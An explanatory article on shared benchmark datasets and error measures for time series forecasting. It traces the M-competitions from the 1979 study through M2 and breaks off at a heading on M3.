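# Shared benchmark archives for time series forecasting and the M-competitions

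## Why forecasting methods are compared on shared datasets

Time series forecasting means predicting a quantity's future values from its past values. Electricity companies forecast demand this way, and hospitals forecast patient numbers. Dozens of methods exist, from one-line rules to large neural networks. Since the 1970s, researchers have compared them by running them on shared collections of data. The best-known collections come from the M-competitions, contests that the forecasting researcher Spyros Makridakis began in 1981. Others are standing archives, where anyone can test a new method on the same data used to test older methods.

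### The forecasting problem and its terms

A bank has to decide how much money to load into a cash machine for the weeks ahead, and it knows how much customers have withdrawn each day so far. Those daily totals are a *time series*: values of one quantity in time order, usually at regular intervals. The *frequency* of a series is how often a value is recorded, here daily. The *forecast horizon* is the number of future steps to predict. NN5, a forecasting contest, used 111 series of daily withdrawals from British cash machines. Each series was 791 days long, and the horizon was 56 days (Godahewa, Bergmeir and colleagues, 2021, *Monash Time Series Forecasting Archive*).

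To test a method, a researcher picks a day in the past, hides everything after it, and compares the forecast with what happened. That day, the last one whose value the method may use, is the *forecast origin*. Results from a single origin can mislead, because an unusual event the week after, such as a machine breakdown, may let a poor method beat a better one by luck. *Rolling Origin* (Svetunkov, 2025) describes the usual remedy, *rolling-origin evaluation*, which repeats the test from several successive origins and averages the errors. Its example has 25 observations and a horizon of three. The first forecast starts from observation 15 and covers 16 to 18, the next starts from 16 and covers 17 to 19, and the last starts from 22 and covers 23 to 25. These eight origins give eight errors at each of the three steps instead of one.

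*Univariate* forecasting predicts one variable from its own past. *Multivariate* forecasting handles several related variables, or *variates*, together. *A Comprehensive Survey of Deep Learning for Time Series Forecasting* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of weather, where past humidity and wind speed can help to predict temperature. A *covariate* is an extra input that is not itself being forecast. For the cash machine, covariates include the holiday calendar, which is known in advance; rainfall, which is known only up to the origin; and the machine's location, which never changes.

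The bank could fit a separate *local model* to the series from each of its 111 cash machines, or it could train one *global model* on all of them. A global model can learn a pattern common to many machines, such as a rush before Christmas, that is too faint to detect in one short history. Developers train a *pretrained model*, also called a time series foundation model, once on a large collection of series from many sources, and users then apply it to new series. A forecast is *zero-shot* if the model has had no training on the dataset it is applied to.

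### The methods

The same few methods turn up in most comparisons.

| Method | How it forecasts |
|---|---|
| Naive | Repeats the last observed value |
| Seasonal naive | Repeats the value from one season earlier, so next Wednesday gets last Wednesday's value |
| Exponential smoothing | Averages past values with weights that shrink with age; fuller versions also track trend and seasonality |
| ARIMA | Predicts from recent values and recent forecast errors, often after replacing the series by its step-to-step changes |
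| Theta | Adds to an exponential smoothing forecast an allowance for trend, taken from a straight line through the history |
| Gradient-boosted trees | Sum many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors the earlier ones left, with past values and covariates as inputs |
| Neural networks | Fit a flexible function from past values to future ones, usually on many series at once |

In the simplest version of exponential smoothing, the forecast is α times the newest value plus (1 − α) times the previous forecast. With α = 0.3, the three most recent values get weights of 0.3, 0.21 and 0.147, starting with the newest. Exponential smoothing, Theta and ARIMA are decades old and still serve as standard benchmarks because they need little computation, are easy to implement and are robust across many patterns, as *Probabilistic forecasting via post-processing prediction errors* (2026) notes.

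### Why theory does not settle the choice

Forecasters can use statistical theory to identify the best method if they know the process that generates a series. If each value equals the previous one plus random noise (a *random walk*), no method beats the naive forecast. If each value equals the one a season earlier plus noise, the seasonal naive forecast is optimal, as the textbook chapter *Low-hanging fruit* points out. But a bank with 791 days of withdrawal data does not know the equation that produced them, and that equation may change.

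Using the most general method available does not guarantee the best forecasts. Simple exponential smoothing gives the same forecasts as one particular ARIMA model, the one with a single differencing step and a single past error, so ARIMA should in theory do at least as well. In large competitions it has regularly done worse. *ARIMA models*, a chapter of the same textbook, suggests that exponential smoothing is more robust. One plausible reason is that the theoretical guarantee assumes the right parameters, while a forecaster has to choose the form of the model and estimate its coefficients from a short, noisy history, and every extra choice adds to the risk of fitting the noise. ARIMA does not always do worse, however. It did well in one part of the M5 competition, where contestants forecast ranges of outcomes.

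So the question is empirical. *The future of forecasting competitions* (Makridakis, Fry and colleagues, 2021) likens forecasting competitions to laboratory experiments in the physical and life sciences.

### Why a win on one dataset says little about another

Time series differ a great deal in what can be predicted about them. The table compares four series, three from the datasets that Godahewa and colleagues collected and one of Google's share price.

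| Series | Frequency and length | Seasonality | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| One client's electricity use | Hourly, 26,304 values (2012–2014) | Strong daily and weekly cycles | Moderate |
| Google's closing share price | Each trading day of 2015 | None to speak of | Nearly the whole of each daily change |
| One road sensor near San Francisco | Hourly, 17,544 values (2015–2016) | Rush hours, different at weekends | Low on ordinary days, with sudden jumps in a jam |
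| A hospital's patient count for one medical product | Monthly, 84 values (2000–2006) | At most a yearly cycle | High |

The electricity client's daily cycle repeats 1,096 times in the data, so a flexible model has plenty of examples to learn from. The hospital's yearly cycle repeats only seven times, so a large model fitted to that one series would mostly fit noise, though a global model could also learn from the other 766 hospital series in the dataset.

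A long series can still be hard to predict. OTexts' *ARIMA models*, from the online textbook by Rob Hyndman and George Athanasopoulos, tests the daily changes in Google's stock price and finds them essentially random and unrelated to previous days' changes. The price is therefore close to a random walk, and the naive forecast is about as good as any other that uses only past prices. Exchange rates behave similarly, so a sophisticated method can gain less from the 7,588 daily values in the exchange-rate dataset listed in *When Do Foundation Models Pay Off?* (2026) than their number suggests.

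Godahewa and colleagues measured such differences across 20 datasets, using features such as trend, seasonal strength and entropy (roughly, how hard a series is to predict). Series from the M-competitions tend to have strong trends and similar neighbouring values, while hospital counts, car-part sales and visits to Wikipedia pages tend to have high entropy. Winning on M-competition data therefore shows that a method handles trends, but is weak evidence of how well it would forecast hospital counts. Even within one field, results may not generalise. The M5 competition used sales from ten American stores of one grocery chain, and Makridakis and colleagues warn that its findings need not apply to a grocer in China, or to another American grocer five years later.

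*Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) tests a version of the idea that a forecaster could describe a new series and look up a suitable method. It scores models on separate structural features, such as several overlapping seasonal cycles or many zeros, and uses each score to recommend three models for real datasets held out of the comparison. A recommendation succeeds if the best model is among the three. The improvements were modest, and a single feature was not enough for a reliable choice.

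Makridakis and colleagues distinguish generic competitions, which use series from many fields, from specific ones, which use data from a single industry or company. The winner of a generic competition is usually the method with the best average performance, which may not be the best in any one field. A specific competition can be more useful to the company concerned, but its results hold only for that data. Which type is better depends on the claim being tested. A grocer choosing a method for its own shops should test it on its own sales, while a researcher who presents a method as a general improvement needs data from many fields to support that claim.

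### How the choice of datasets can produce a winner

Researchers who introduce a new method normally choose the test datasets themselves, and often choose only a few. Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, found that the models they reviewed had typically been tested on three to six datasets. They then measured how easily a selection that small can make a method look better than it is.

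They ran 13 methods: seven classical ones, among them seasonal naive, exponential smoothing, ARIMA and Theta, and six neural networks. Their data covered about 130,000 series in 13 commonly used datasets (the paper's table lists 14), including M3, M4, M5, tourism, road traffic and readings from electricity transformers. They ranked the methods on each subset of datasets of a given size by sMAPE, an error measure that divides each error by the average size of the forecast and the actual value. Then they counted how many methods came first, or in the top three, on at least one subset.

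Depending on which four datasets were chosen, six of the 13 methods (46%) could come first and ten (77%) could reach the top three. With three datasets, seven methods (about 54%) could come first and twelve (about 92%) could reach the top three. Using six datasets instead of three cut the risk of wrongly naming a method the best by about 40%, but 77% of the methods could still reach the top three with six.

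There are 715 ways to choose four datasets from thirteen, and a method with uneven results can look good if just one of those selections favors it. Two of the neural networks, TCN and Informer, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset. Informer could appear to be the best method on a selection of five datasets, and TCN on a selection of six. Exponential smoothing and the neural network NHITS shared the best median rank, but exponential smoothing was more consistent.

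These percentages are upper bounds, because they assume an author who tries every combination of datasets and reports the most favorable one. They do not show how many authors do this, and someone who picks four datasets for convenience will usually miss the most favorable four. The exact figures also depend on the datasets and methods compared. Six of the 14 datasets in the table are subsets of M3 and M4, and the methods include neither gradient-boosted trees nor pretrained models. The same kind of instability is known elsewhere in machine learning. *Benchmarking on Tasks That Matter* (2026) discusses it as the "benchmark lottery", in which even modest changes to the set of tests can produce a different winner.

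### What a shared archive has to fix

Machine learning researchers had met the problem earlier. The UCI repository, at the University of California, Irvine, has long supplied the field with common datasets. It inspired the UCR archive, which researchers at the University of California, Riverside, opened in 2002. The UCR archive is for time series *classification*, in which a method assigns a whole series to a category, such as the species of a leaf from its outline. *The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) reports that in the first decade of that research, most papers tested methods on a single artificial dataset that the researchers had made themselves. The archive began with 16 datasets and had 128 by 2018.

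Its curators divided each dataset once into training and test data, and published the scores of three simple baselines. Critics objected to the single division because a result may depend on it. Dau and colleagues defend it because it makes results exactly reproducible. If the division is fixed and the method involves no randomness, any gap between two runs of the method points to a mistake, whereas a small gap may be either chance or a bug when every team divides the data at random.

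Shared datasets did not stop researchers from choosing which results to report. From about 2006 to 2011, the curators gave access only to people who informally pledged to test on every dataset, but some still reported only a subset. To show the harm, Dau and colleagues invented a deliberately useless method that discards the first quarter of every series and compares what is left. It beat the standard baseline on all 20 datasets they chose, but across the 85 datasets then in the archive, it won by at least one percentage point on 19 and lost or drew on the other 66.

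A forecasting archive has to specify more than the data, because teams can run different tests on the same series. Suppose two teams report errors on the cash-machine series. The records have gaps, and a team that fills them with zeros has a different series from one that fills them with typical values for the same weekday. A seven-day horizon is easier than a 56-day one. The forecast origins matter too, since one team's test weeks may include Christmas. So does the error measure, because methods can rank differently under different measures. Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025), in *fev-bench*, call the combination of a dataset, horizon, forecast origins, inputs and error measure a *task*. They add that many benchmarks supply data without scoring code, so each team writes its own and the results stop being comparable.

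Comparisons also need fixed baselines, because an error figure means little unless the reader knows how a simple method would have scored. Roque and colleagues give the example of transformers, the type of neural network behind modern language models. Many papers reported that transformers improved forecasting, until a 2022 comparison found that a one-layer linear model outperformed them on several of the usual datasets.

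*Are We Winning the Wrong Game?* (Phungtua-eng and Yamamoto, 2026) traces how the paper on the Informer model also set a standard test for long-range forecasting, with fixed datasets, two average error measures and horizons such as 96, 192, 336 and 720 steps. The test made results reproducible, but it also created a risk that researchers would treat a better score on it as the goal. Such a standard can be arbitrary, since 720 steps cover thirty days of hourly readings but only five days of ten-minute readings, regardless of how far ahead the user needs to forecast.

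## How forecast errors are measured on series of different scales

Suppose two methods each forecast electricity demand in kilowatts, cash withdrawals in dollars and a hospital's patient numbers. Method A is off by 50 kilowatts, 900 dollars and 2 patients on average, and method B by 40 kilowatts, 1,000 dollars and 1 patient. Averaging the three numbers gives 317 for A and 347 for B, so A looks better. Measuring withdrawals in thousands of dollars instead changes the averages to 17.6 and 14, so B looks better even though the forecasts are the same.

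An archive that covers several fields contains series on different scales, so it needs an error measure without units. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) review several dozen measures in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* and conclude that none suits every kind of series.

Write $y_t$ for the actual value at time $t$, $\hat y_t$ for the forecast, $n$ for the number of values in the history and $h$ for the horizon. The two usual raw measures are the mean absolute error (MAE) and the root mean squared error (RMSE):

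$$\text{MAE}=\frac1h\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}|y_t-\hat y_t|\qquad \text{RMSE}=\sqrt{\frac1h\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}(y_t-\hat y_t)^2}$$

Both depend on the unit, and series with large values dominate any average across series. But a shop that forecasts all its products in units sold, or in dollars, may care most about its big sellers, and Hewamalage and colleagues see no need to rescale in that case.

### Percentage errors and sMAPE

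The oldest way to compare errors across scales is the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE), which divides each error by the actual value and averages the absolute percentages. It was the primary measure of the first M-competition. MAPE is easy to explain to a manager, but it is undefined when an actual value is zero. It also means little on a scale with an arbitrary zero, such as Celsius, where an error of two degrees is 10% at 20 °C and 200% at 1 °C. Finally, it favors low forecasts, because when a quantity cannot be negative, a forecast that is too low can be off by at most 100%, while one that is too high can be off by any percentage.

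The symmetric version, sMAPE, divides by the average of forecast and actual value instead:

$$\text{sMAPE}=\frac1h\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}\frac{200\,|y_t-\hat y_t|}{|y_t|+|\hat y_t|}$$

Suppose a non-seasonal series has the history 100, 110, 105, 115. The next two actual values are 120 and 118, and the method forecast 115 for both, so the errors are 5 and 3. The first error gives 200 × 5 / 235 = 4.26% and the second gives 200 × 3 / 233 = 2.58%. The sMAPE is the average of the two, about 3.4%.

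The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) is symmetric in that swapping the forecast and the actual value leaves the score unchanged. However, it gives a larger error to a forecast below the actual value than to one the same distance above it. If the actual value is 100, a forecast of 90 scores 10.5% and a forecast of 110 scores 9.5%, which gives a slight advantage to methods that forecast too high.

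The symmetric mean absolute percentage error (sMAPE) fails when the actual value is 0. Every positive forecast then gets the worst possible score, 200%, however close it is. A forecast of 0.1 gives 200 × 0.1 / 0.1 = 200%, and a forecast of 50 gives 200 × 50 / 50 = 200%. A correct forecast of 0 gives zero divided by zero, which is undefined.

sMAPE does have a practical advantage in its ceiling of 200%, because a single disastrous forecast cannot swamp the average over thousands of series. It also needs nothing from the history. On seasonal series, however, percentage measures play down the peaks. Missing an evening peak of 1,000 kilowatts by 100 counts about as much as missing a night-time load of 100 kilowatts by 10, and for an electricity company the peak is usually what matters.

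### Scaling by the series' own history

Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, rejected all the measures used in the first and third M-competitions. They tested four simple methods on a series from the M3 competition, the monthly returns on Disney shares, and the sales of a lubricant. Most measures were infinite or undefined in at least one case. Percentage errors failed on the zeros in the Disney and lubricant series. Relative errors, which divide each error by the naive forecast's error at the same step, failed when consecutive values were equal, because the naive forecast's error was then zero. The sMAPE could be negative on the Disney returns, because the version used in M3 had no absolute values in the denominator. This did not affect M3, where all the data were positive.

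Their proposal, the mean absolute scaled error (MASE), takes its divisor from the history:

$$\text{MASE}=\frac{\frac1h\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}|y_t-\hat y_t|}{\frac1{n-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}$$

For a non-seasonal series, $m$ is 1 and the denominator is the average error of the one-step-ahead naive forecast over the history. For seasonal data, $m$ is usually the length of the season, such as 12 for monthly data, and the denominator is the average error of the seasonal naive forecast. In the example, the history moves by 10, 5 and 10, an average of 8.33. The two forecast errors average 4, so MASE is 4 / 8.33 = 0.48.

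A method can have a MASE below 1 without beating the naive forecast over the test period, although values below 1 are often read as showing that it did. In the example, forecasting 115 for both steps is the naive forecast, since 115 was the last observed value, and it scores 0.48 because the series moved less in the test period than it had before. A method can also score above 1 while beating the naive forecast over the test period. This happens more often with long horizons, because the numerator then includes errors many steps ahead while the denominator covers only one step (or one season). Hewamalage and colleagues construct a series that changes abruptly at the forecast origin, on which a model scores above 1 although the seasonal naive forecast does even worse over the same period.

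MASE divides by an average over the whole history, so a few zeros or repeated values cause no problems. It also treats errors above and below the actual value alike, and works on series with trends. Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, adds that MASE is compatible with the standard Diebold–Mariano test of whether two methods are equally accurate, while several other measures lack the mathematical properties that the test assumes.

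MASE works poorly when a series' history hardly changes. If the forecast errors are still 5 and 3 but the history is 100, 100, 100, 101, the naive errors are 0, 0 and 1, with an average of 0.33, and MASE rises from 0.48 to 12. If the last value is 100.1 instead of 101, MASE is 120. If all four values are equal, it is undefined. One such series can distort an average. If 99 series score 0.9 and one scores 120, the mean is 2.09. Benchmark builders can screen for the problem, as Shchur and colleagues did for the tasks in fev-bench.

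### The overall weighted average of M4

The organisers of the M4 competition used sMAPE and MASE together. They averaged each measure over all the series, divided it by the score of a benchmark called Naive 2, and took the mean of the two ratios. Naive 2 is the naive forecast applied to seasonally adjusted data, with the seasonal pattern put back afterwards. The result is the overall weighted average (OWA):

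$$\text{OWA}=\frac12\left(\frac{\text{sMAPE}}{\text{sMAPE}_{\text{Naive 2}}}+\frac{\text{MASE}}{\text{MASE}_{\text{Naive 2}}}\right)$$

If Naive 2 has an sMAPE of 14% and a MASE of 2.0, a method that scores 12.6% and 1.7 has ratios of 0.90 and 0.85 and an OWA of 0.875. An OWA below 1 means that the method beat Naive 2 on the same test data, at least on the average of the two ratios. The forecast of 115 in the worked example has an OWA of 1 because Naive 2 makes the same forecast.

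Egrioglu and Fildes (2020) report a correlation of about 0.90 between sMAPE and MASE in M4, but the two can still rank methods differently, and the OWA settles such disagreements by giving them equal weight. It keeps the faults of both measures, since sMAPE fails on zeros and a few nearly constant series can inflate the average MASE. Kolassa (2020) raised a more basic objection in *Why the “best” point forecast depends on the error or accuracy measure*, an invited commentary on M4. Different measures have different best forecasts, so a contestant who submits one set of numbers cannot do as well as possible on all of them. Shchur and colleagues cite this argument against combining conflicting measures within one task, because doing so leaves the forecaster's aim unclear.

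### Which forecast gets the best score

A shop sells a spare part in batches. In seven weeks out of ten it sells none, in the other three it sells ten, and nobody can tell in advance which weeks those will be. The shop needs one number as its forecast for every week. Three candidates are zero, which is the median; three, which is the mean; and ten, the size of a batch. (For sMAPE, a correct forecast of zero counts here as no error.)

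| Forecast for every week | MAE | RMSE | sMAPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 5.5 | 60% |
| 3 | 4.2 | 4.6 | 172% |
| 10 | 7.0 | 8.4 | 140% |

A forecast of zero minimizes MAE, so a shop that chose its method by MAE would never stock the part. Raising a forecast by one unit reduces the absolute error in weeks when sales are above the forecast and increases it in the other weeks. Raising it therefore lowers the MAE only while more than half of the outcomes lie above it. The best forecast is thus the median, which is zero because more than half the weeks have no sales. The mean minimizes squared error, which gives extra weight to the large misses in the three busy weeks. MASE only divides the MAE by a constant for each series, so its best forecast is the same.

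A flat forecast can therefore score well on a spiky series, while a method that predicts spikes can be penalized twice for a single mistimed one. If it forecasts a sale of ten one week too early, it is wrong by ten in both weeks, while a forecast of zero throughout is wrong by ten only once. Under squared error, the best flat forecast is three instead of zero, but it still scores better than a realistic pattern of spikes in the wrong weeks. A flat forecast can still be a good one. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that the naive forecast, which is unbeatable on a random walk, is a horizontal line that looks nothing like the future series.

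Skewed data have the same problem even without zeros. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), a later commentary that builds on Kolassa's argument, uses the example of a gamma distribution with a mean of 2 and a long tail of high values. The best forecast is 2 for squared error, 1.678 for absolute error and 0.693 for MAPE, so a forecaster who tunes a method to MAPE would predict about a third of the average demand. If two independent products both follow this distribution, the best forecast of their total under MAPE is 2.674, almost twice the sum of the two separate forecasts. Only the means are sure to add up, which matters to a retailer whose product forecasts must agree with its store forecasts.

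Hyndman's *Another Look at Forecast Accuracy Metrics for Intermittent Demand* (2006) recommended MASE for intermittent series because older measures often gave infinite or undefined values on them. MASE avoids that problem, but a useless forecast can still score better than a useful one. Hewamalage and colleagues therefore advise using squared errors for these series.

The mismatch can also distort comparisons between methods. Gneiting, in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009), warns of "grossly misguided inferences" when the error measure does not match the forecasting task. Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that score every method by MAE but train only their own method to minimise absolute error. The competing methods are trained to minimise squared error, so they forecast the mean, although forecasting the median would minimise the expected MAE.

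### The weighted measure of M5

The M5 competition of 2020 used daily sales at Walmart, many of them zero on most days. Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2020), in *The M5 Accuracy competition*, explain that they wanted forecasts of average sales and that absolute errors would have favored forecasts close to zero. They replaced MASE with its squared counterpart, the root mean squared scaled error (RMSSE), and weighted the series:

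$$\text{RMSSE}=\sqrt{\frac{\frac1h\sum_{t=n+1}^{n+h}(y_t-\hat y_t)^2}{\frac1{n-1}\sum_{t=2}^{n}(y_t-y_{t-1})^2}}\qquad \text{WRMSSE}=\sum_i w_i\,\text{RMSSE}_i$$

In the worked example, the squared forecast errors of 25 and 9 average 17, and the squared changes in the history average 75, so RMSSE is √(17/75) = 0.48, almost the same as MASE. The denominator covers only the period after a product's first sale, because a long run of zeros before then would shrink it and inflate the score.

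The weight $w_i$ depends on the dollar sales of series $i$ in the last 28 days of the training data. Suppose one product brought in 9,000 dollars and another 1,000, and a method scores 0.5 on the first and 1.0 on the second. The weighted score is 0.55, while a plain average would be 0.75. M5 also scored forecasts at 12 levels of detail, from total sales down to single products in single stores, and gave each level the same total weight. The single series for total sales therefore counts as much as all 30,490 bottom-level series combined.

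These weights make sense for a retailer, since an error on a product that brings in more money usually costs more. But they also make the result depend on one company's prices and sales in one month, and a method could win while forecasting thousands of slow-selling products badly. Because errors are squared, one error of 10 counts as much as a hundred errors of 1, so a few unusual days can determine a series' score.

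### Quantile loss and CRPS

The shop with the spare part does not really need a single number. It needs to know how much stock will last through most weeks, and that is a quantile. The 0.9 quantile is the value that sales should stay at or below nine times out of ten. For a quantile level $q$ and a forecast $\hat y$ of that quantile, the quantile loss, also called pinball loss, is

$$\rho_q(y,\hat y)=\begin{cases}2q\,|y-\hat y| & \text{if the forecast is too low}\\ 2(1-q)\,|y-\hat y| & \text{if it is too high}\end{cases}$$

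At $q=0.9$, a forecast that is too low has nine times the loss of one that is too high by the same amount, so the average loss is lowest when only a tenth of the outcomes lie above the forecast. In the spare-part example, the average loss at $q=0.9$ is 5.4 for a forecast of zero, 4.2 for three and 1.4 for ten. At $q=0.5$, errors in either direction are weighted equally, and the loss equals the absolute error.

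Quantile loss is in the unit of the series, so it too needs scaling. The scaled quantile loss (SQL) divides it by the same historical error as MASE, series by series. The weighted quantile loss (WQL) adds up the losses over all series and steps in a dataset and divides by the sum of the actual values:

$$\text{SQL}_q=\frac{\frac1h\sum_t\rho_q(y_t,\hat y_t)}{\frac1{n-m}\sum_{t=m+1}^{n}|y_t-y_{t-m}|}\qquad \text{WQL}_q=\frac{\sum_{i,t}\rho_q(y_{i,t},\hat y_{i,t})}{\sum_{i,t}|y_{i,t}|}$$

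An overall score averages these losses over several quantile levels, often 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9. If a method gives 125 as its 0.9 quantile for both steps of the worked example, the losses are 1.0 and 1.4. The scaled loss at the 0.9 level is then 1.2 / 8.33 = 0.144, and the weighted loss is 2.4 / 238 = 0.010. For a median forecast of 115, the scaled loss is 0.48, the same as MASE.

The weighted form is more common in benchmarks. It rarely runs into a zero denominator, because it divides by the total of a whole dataset, but large series dominate it. In a dataset with one electricity client at 1,000 kilowatts and nine at 10 kilowatts, an error of 5% on the large client adds more to the score than errors of 50% on all nine small ones. Shchur and colleagues chose the scaled form as their main measure for this reason. The scaled form, like MASE, fails on nearly constant histories.

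Both are related to the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which rates a whole probability distribution. If $F(x)$ is the forecast probability that the outcome is at most $x$, then

$$\text{CRPS}(F,y)=\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\bigl(F(x)-\mathbf 1\{x\ge y\}\bigr)^2dx=\int_0^1\rho_q\bigl(y,F^{-1}(q)\bigr)\,dq$$

The symbol $\mathbf 1\{x\ge y\}$ is 1 when $x$ is at least $y$ and 0 otherwise, and $F^{-1}(q)$ is the forecast's $q$ quantile. The second integral shows that CRPS is the quantile loss averaged over every level between 0 and 1, so an average over nine levels approximates it. For a forecast that puts all its probability on one value, CRPS is the absolute error. The approximation is weakest in the tails, because a score based on the levels from 0.1 to 0.9 is the same for two forecasts that differ only in the most extreme tenth of outcomes, which may be the outcomes a flood planner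 cares about.

Quantile loss avoids the dispute over mean and median because the forecaster knows which quantile to supply at each level, though producing sensible quantiles is harder. Kolassa (2021), in *Commentary on the M5 forecasting competition*, objects that M5's benchmark methods derived their quantiles from a normal distribution, which makes little sense for small counts. For example, a product with mean sales of 0.3 a day and a standard deviation of 0.6 would get a 0.1 quantile of about −0.5 units.

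### How much the choice matters

The first M-competition found that rankings depend on the measure, but the differences are often small. Koutsandreas and colleagues (2021), in *On the selection of forecasting accuracy measures*, compared common measures in a large empirical study and found only small discrepancies between the average rankings they produced. According to Hewamalage and colleagues, the same study found that training a method on one measure and testing it on another made little difference to accuracy. This is good evidence that a clear winner over a large collection did not win because of the measure chosen, but it is weaker evidence about a single dataset full of zeros. The spare part example shows that the best forecast for such data under one measure can be the worst under another.

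A better score may also not change the user's decision. In Kolassa's example, a product sells three units in a week. A forecast of four is better than a forecast of six, but if the store has no stock and can only order packs of eight, it orders one pack either way. Of 929 products at one European retailer, only 168 came in packs of one.

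## The first shared collections, from the 1970s to M3

David Reid compared forecasting methods in his 1969 doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham. Hyndman's *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions* describes the thesis as probably the first substantial study of forecast accuracy. Paul Newbold and Clive Granger built on Reid's work and published a comparison on 106 series in 1974. In 1979, Spyros Makridakis and Michèle Hibon compared many more methods on 111 series. Both pairs of researchers produced all the forecasts themselves, so Makridakis, Fry and colleagues (2021) count their work as studies and the M-competition, whose results appeared in 1982, as the first competition.

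### The dispute at the Royal Statistical Society

Newbold and Granger presented their results to the Royal Statistical Society, and Makridakis and Hibon presented theirs there five years later. Many of the statisticians in the discussions favored the Box–Jenkins method, a procedure by George Box and Gwilym Jenkins for choosing an ARIMA model. The analyst studies a graph of the series and the correlations between its present and past values, picks a form of model, and estimates its coefficients. If the remaining errors contain a pattern, the analyst tries another model.

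Newbold and Granger had found that averaging the forecasts of different methods improved accuracy. This made little sense to anyone who believed that each series follows a definite model, which the analyst has to find. On this view, the right model already gives the best possible forecast, so averaging it with another should only make it worse. Maurice Priestley therefore said that the case for combining seemed to depend on the Box–Jenkins model being inadequate. Another discussant, G. J. A. Stern, thought combined methods were "non-starters". Jenkins distrusted automatic forecasting and said that "model building is best done by the human brain".

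The argument grew sharper in 1979, when *Accuracy of Forecasting* (Makridakis and Hibon, 1979) reported that simple methods did better than ARIMA models. The paper also tried to explain why three earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions, and related accuracy to the characteristics of each series. Priestley replied that a method's performance depends on the model the series obeys, the analyst's ability to identify and fit that model, and the error measure. Chris Chatfield doubted that Box–Jenkins, properly applied, could do worse than so many simple methods. He suspected that the analysts lacked skill, since they were "more at home with simple procedures than with Box-Jenkins". Makridakis and Hibon answered Priestley that "empirical evidence is in disagreement with his theoretical arguments", and advised Chatfield to read some psychological literature on bias.

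Simple methods can still win under Priestley's conditions, because an analyst with a short, noisy history may pick the wrong model. The results were evidence against the further assumption that a competent analyst can usually identify the model well enough to beat a simple rule. Chatfield's objection was harder to dismiss, because one person had run all the methods in the 1979 study and Box–Jenkins requires much more judgment than exponential smoothing. The obvious test was to have specialists run the methods they knew best.

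### The M-competition

*The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* (Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues, 1982) reports that test. Seven experts forecast up to 1,001 series with 24 methods, eight of which were simple methods repeated on seasonally adjusted data. Some experts entered their own methods, such as Lewandowski's forecasting system and Parzen's ARARMA, a relative of ARIMA.

The organisers filled quotas with series from companies, industries and national statistics, so the sample was varied but not random. The forecasters fitted their models without the last six values of each yearly series, the last eight of each quarterly series and the last 18 of each monthly series, and forecast those values. Each series therefore had one forecast origin. The table compares this collection with the one used in M3, the competition Makridakis and Hibon ran in the late 1990s.

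| | M (1982) | M3 (2000) |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly series | 181 | 645 |
| Quarterly series | 203 | 756 |
| Monthly series | 617 | 1,428 |
| Other frequencies | none | 174 |
| Company data ("micro") | 302 | 828 |
| Industry | 236 | 519 |
| National economy ("macro") | 319 | 731 |
| Finance | no such group | 308 |
| Demography | 144 | 413 |
| Other fields | no such group | 204 |
| Observations per series | 9 to 132 | 14 to 126 |
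| Horizon (yearly, quarterly, monthly) | 6, 8, 18 | 6, 8, 18 |

Box–Jenkins took more than an hour per series on average, so forecasting all 1,001 series would have taken about six months of full-time work. The organisers let participants with laborious methods forecast a subsample of 111 instead. They chose a starting point at random, series 4, and took every ninth series from there. Box–Jenkins and the methods of Lewandowski and Parzen ran only on these 111, none of which came from the 1979 study. An automatic method by Carbone and Longini forecast all 1,001 series in about three hours of computer time.

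Other researchers could write to the nearest of three organisers for a computer tape with the series, the forecasts and the scoring programs. They could then check the results and test new methods on the same data.

Makridakis and colleagues compared seven more elaborate methods, including Box–Jenkins, with simple exponential smoothing on seasonally adjusted data. None of the seven differed significantly from it in average rank across all types of series. The experts' ARIMA models were thus about as accurate as a formula with one smoothing parameter, although 111 series may be too few to detect a small advantage. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) made the stronger claim that simple models were more accurate than ARIMA in the 1979 study and in the first two competitions.

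Part of the problem seems to be how the Box–Jenkins procedure chooses a model. On data from the M-competition, simple models that use only the last one or two values can forecast more accurately than models chosen by the full procedure. This supports Makridakis and Hibon, because the careful model identification their critics recommended could make forecasts worse.

The differences were larger within particular types of series. On yearly data, which often have strong trends, methods that project a trend did better than simple exponential smoothing, which forecasts a flat line. Simple exponential smoothing did relatively well on monthly data and company data. Lewandowski's method had an average percentage error of 13.7% on company series and 18.2% on macroeconomic ones, while Parzen's had 18.4% and 11.2%. These figures come from only 33 company series and 35 macroeconomic ones, but they suggest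 that a different mix of series could have produced a different leader. Makridakis and colleagues suggested that sophisticated methods lose their advantage when the data are noisy, and that some of them extrapolate too much trend.

### M2, with human forecasters in real time

One criticism of the M-competition was that its participants lacked information that forecasters inside a company would have. For example, someone who knows that a machine has broken down can adjust a sales forecast. *The M2-Competition* (1993) was meant to address this.

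The M2 competition had only 29 series, 23 from four companies and six from macroeconomic statistics, with data from the United States and France. *M2 competition*, a page by the organisers' forecasting centre, MOFC, explains that they multiplied the company figures by a constant to keep them confidential. This does not affect percentage errors. Five human forecasters took part, alongside 11 automatic methods.

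The participants received the first data in the summer of 1987 and could ask the companies questions through an intermediary. They got updated figures in October and submitted forecasts by the end of November. A year later they received an analysis of their errors and forecast again. The organisers began the final evaluation in April 1991, when they had the actual values up to December 1990. No participant could have tuned a method to these values, because nobody knew them when the participants made their forecasts.

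Despite the extra information, *The M2-competition* found few or no differences in accuracy from the M-competition or the 1979 study. Chatfield praised the design but felt that participants still had less access to the companies than an in-house forecaster would. The test also used only 29 series, most of them from the same four companies, so it could easily have missed a modest benefit from human judgment.

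### M3 and the Theta method

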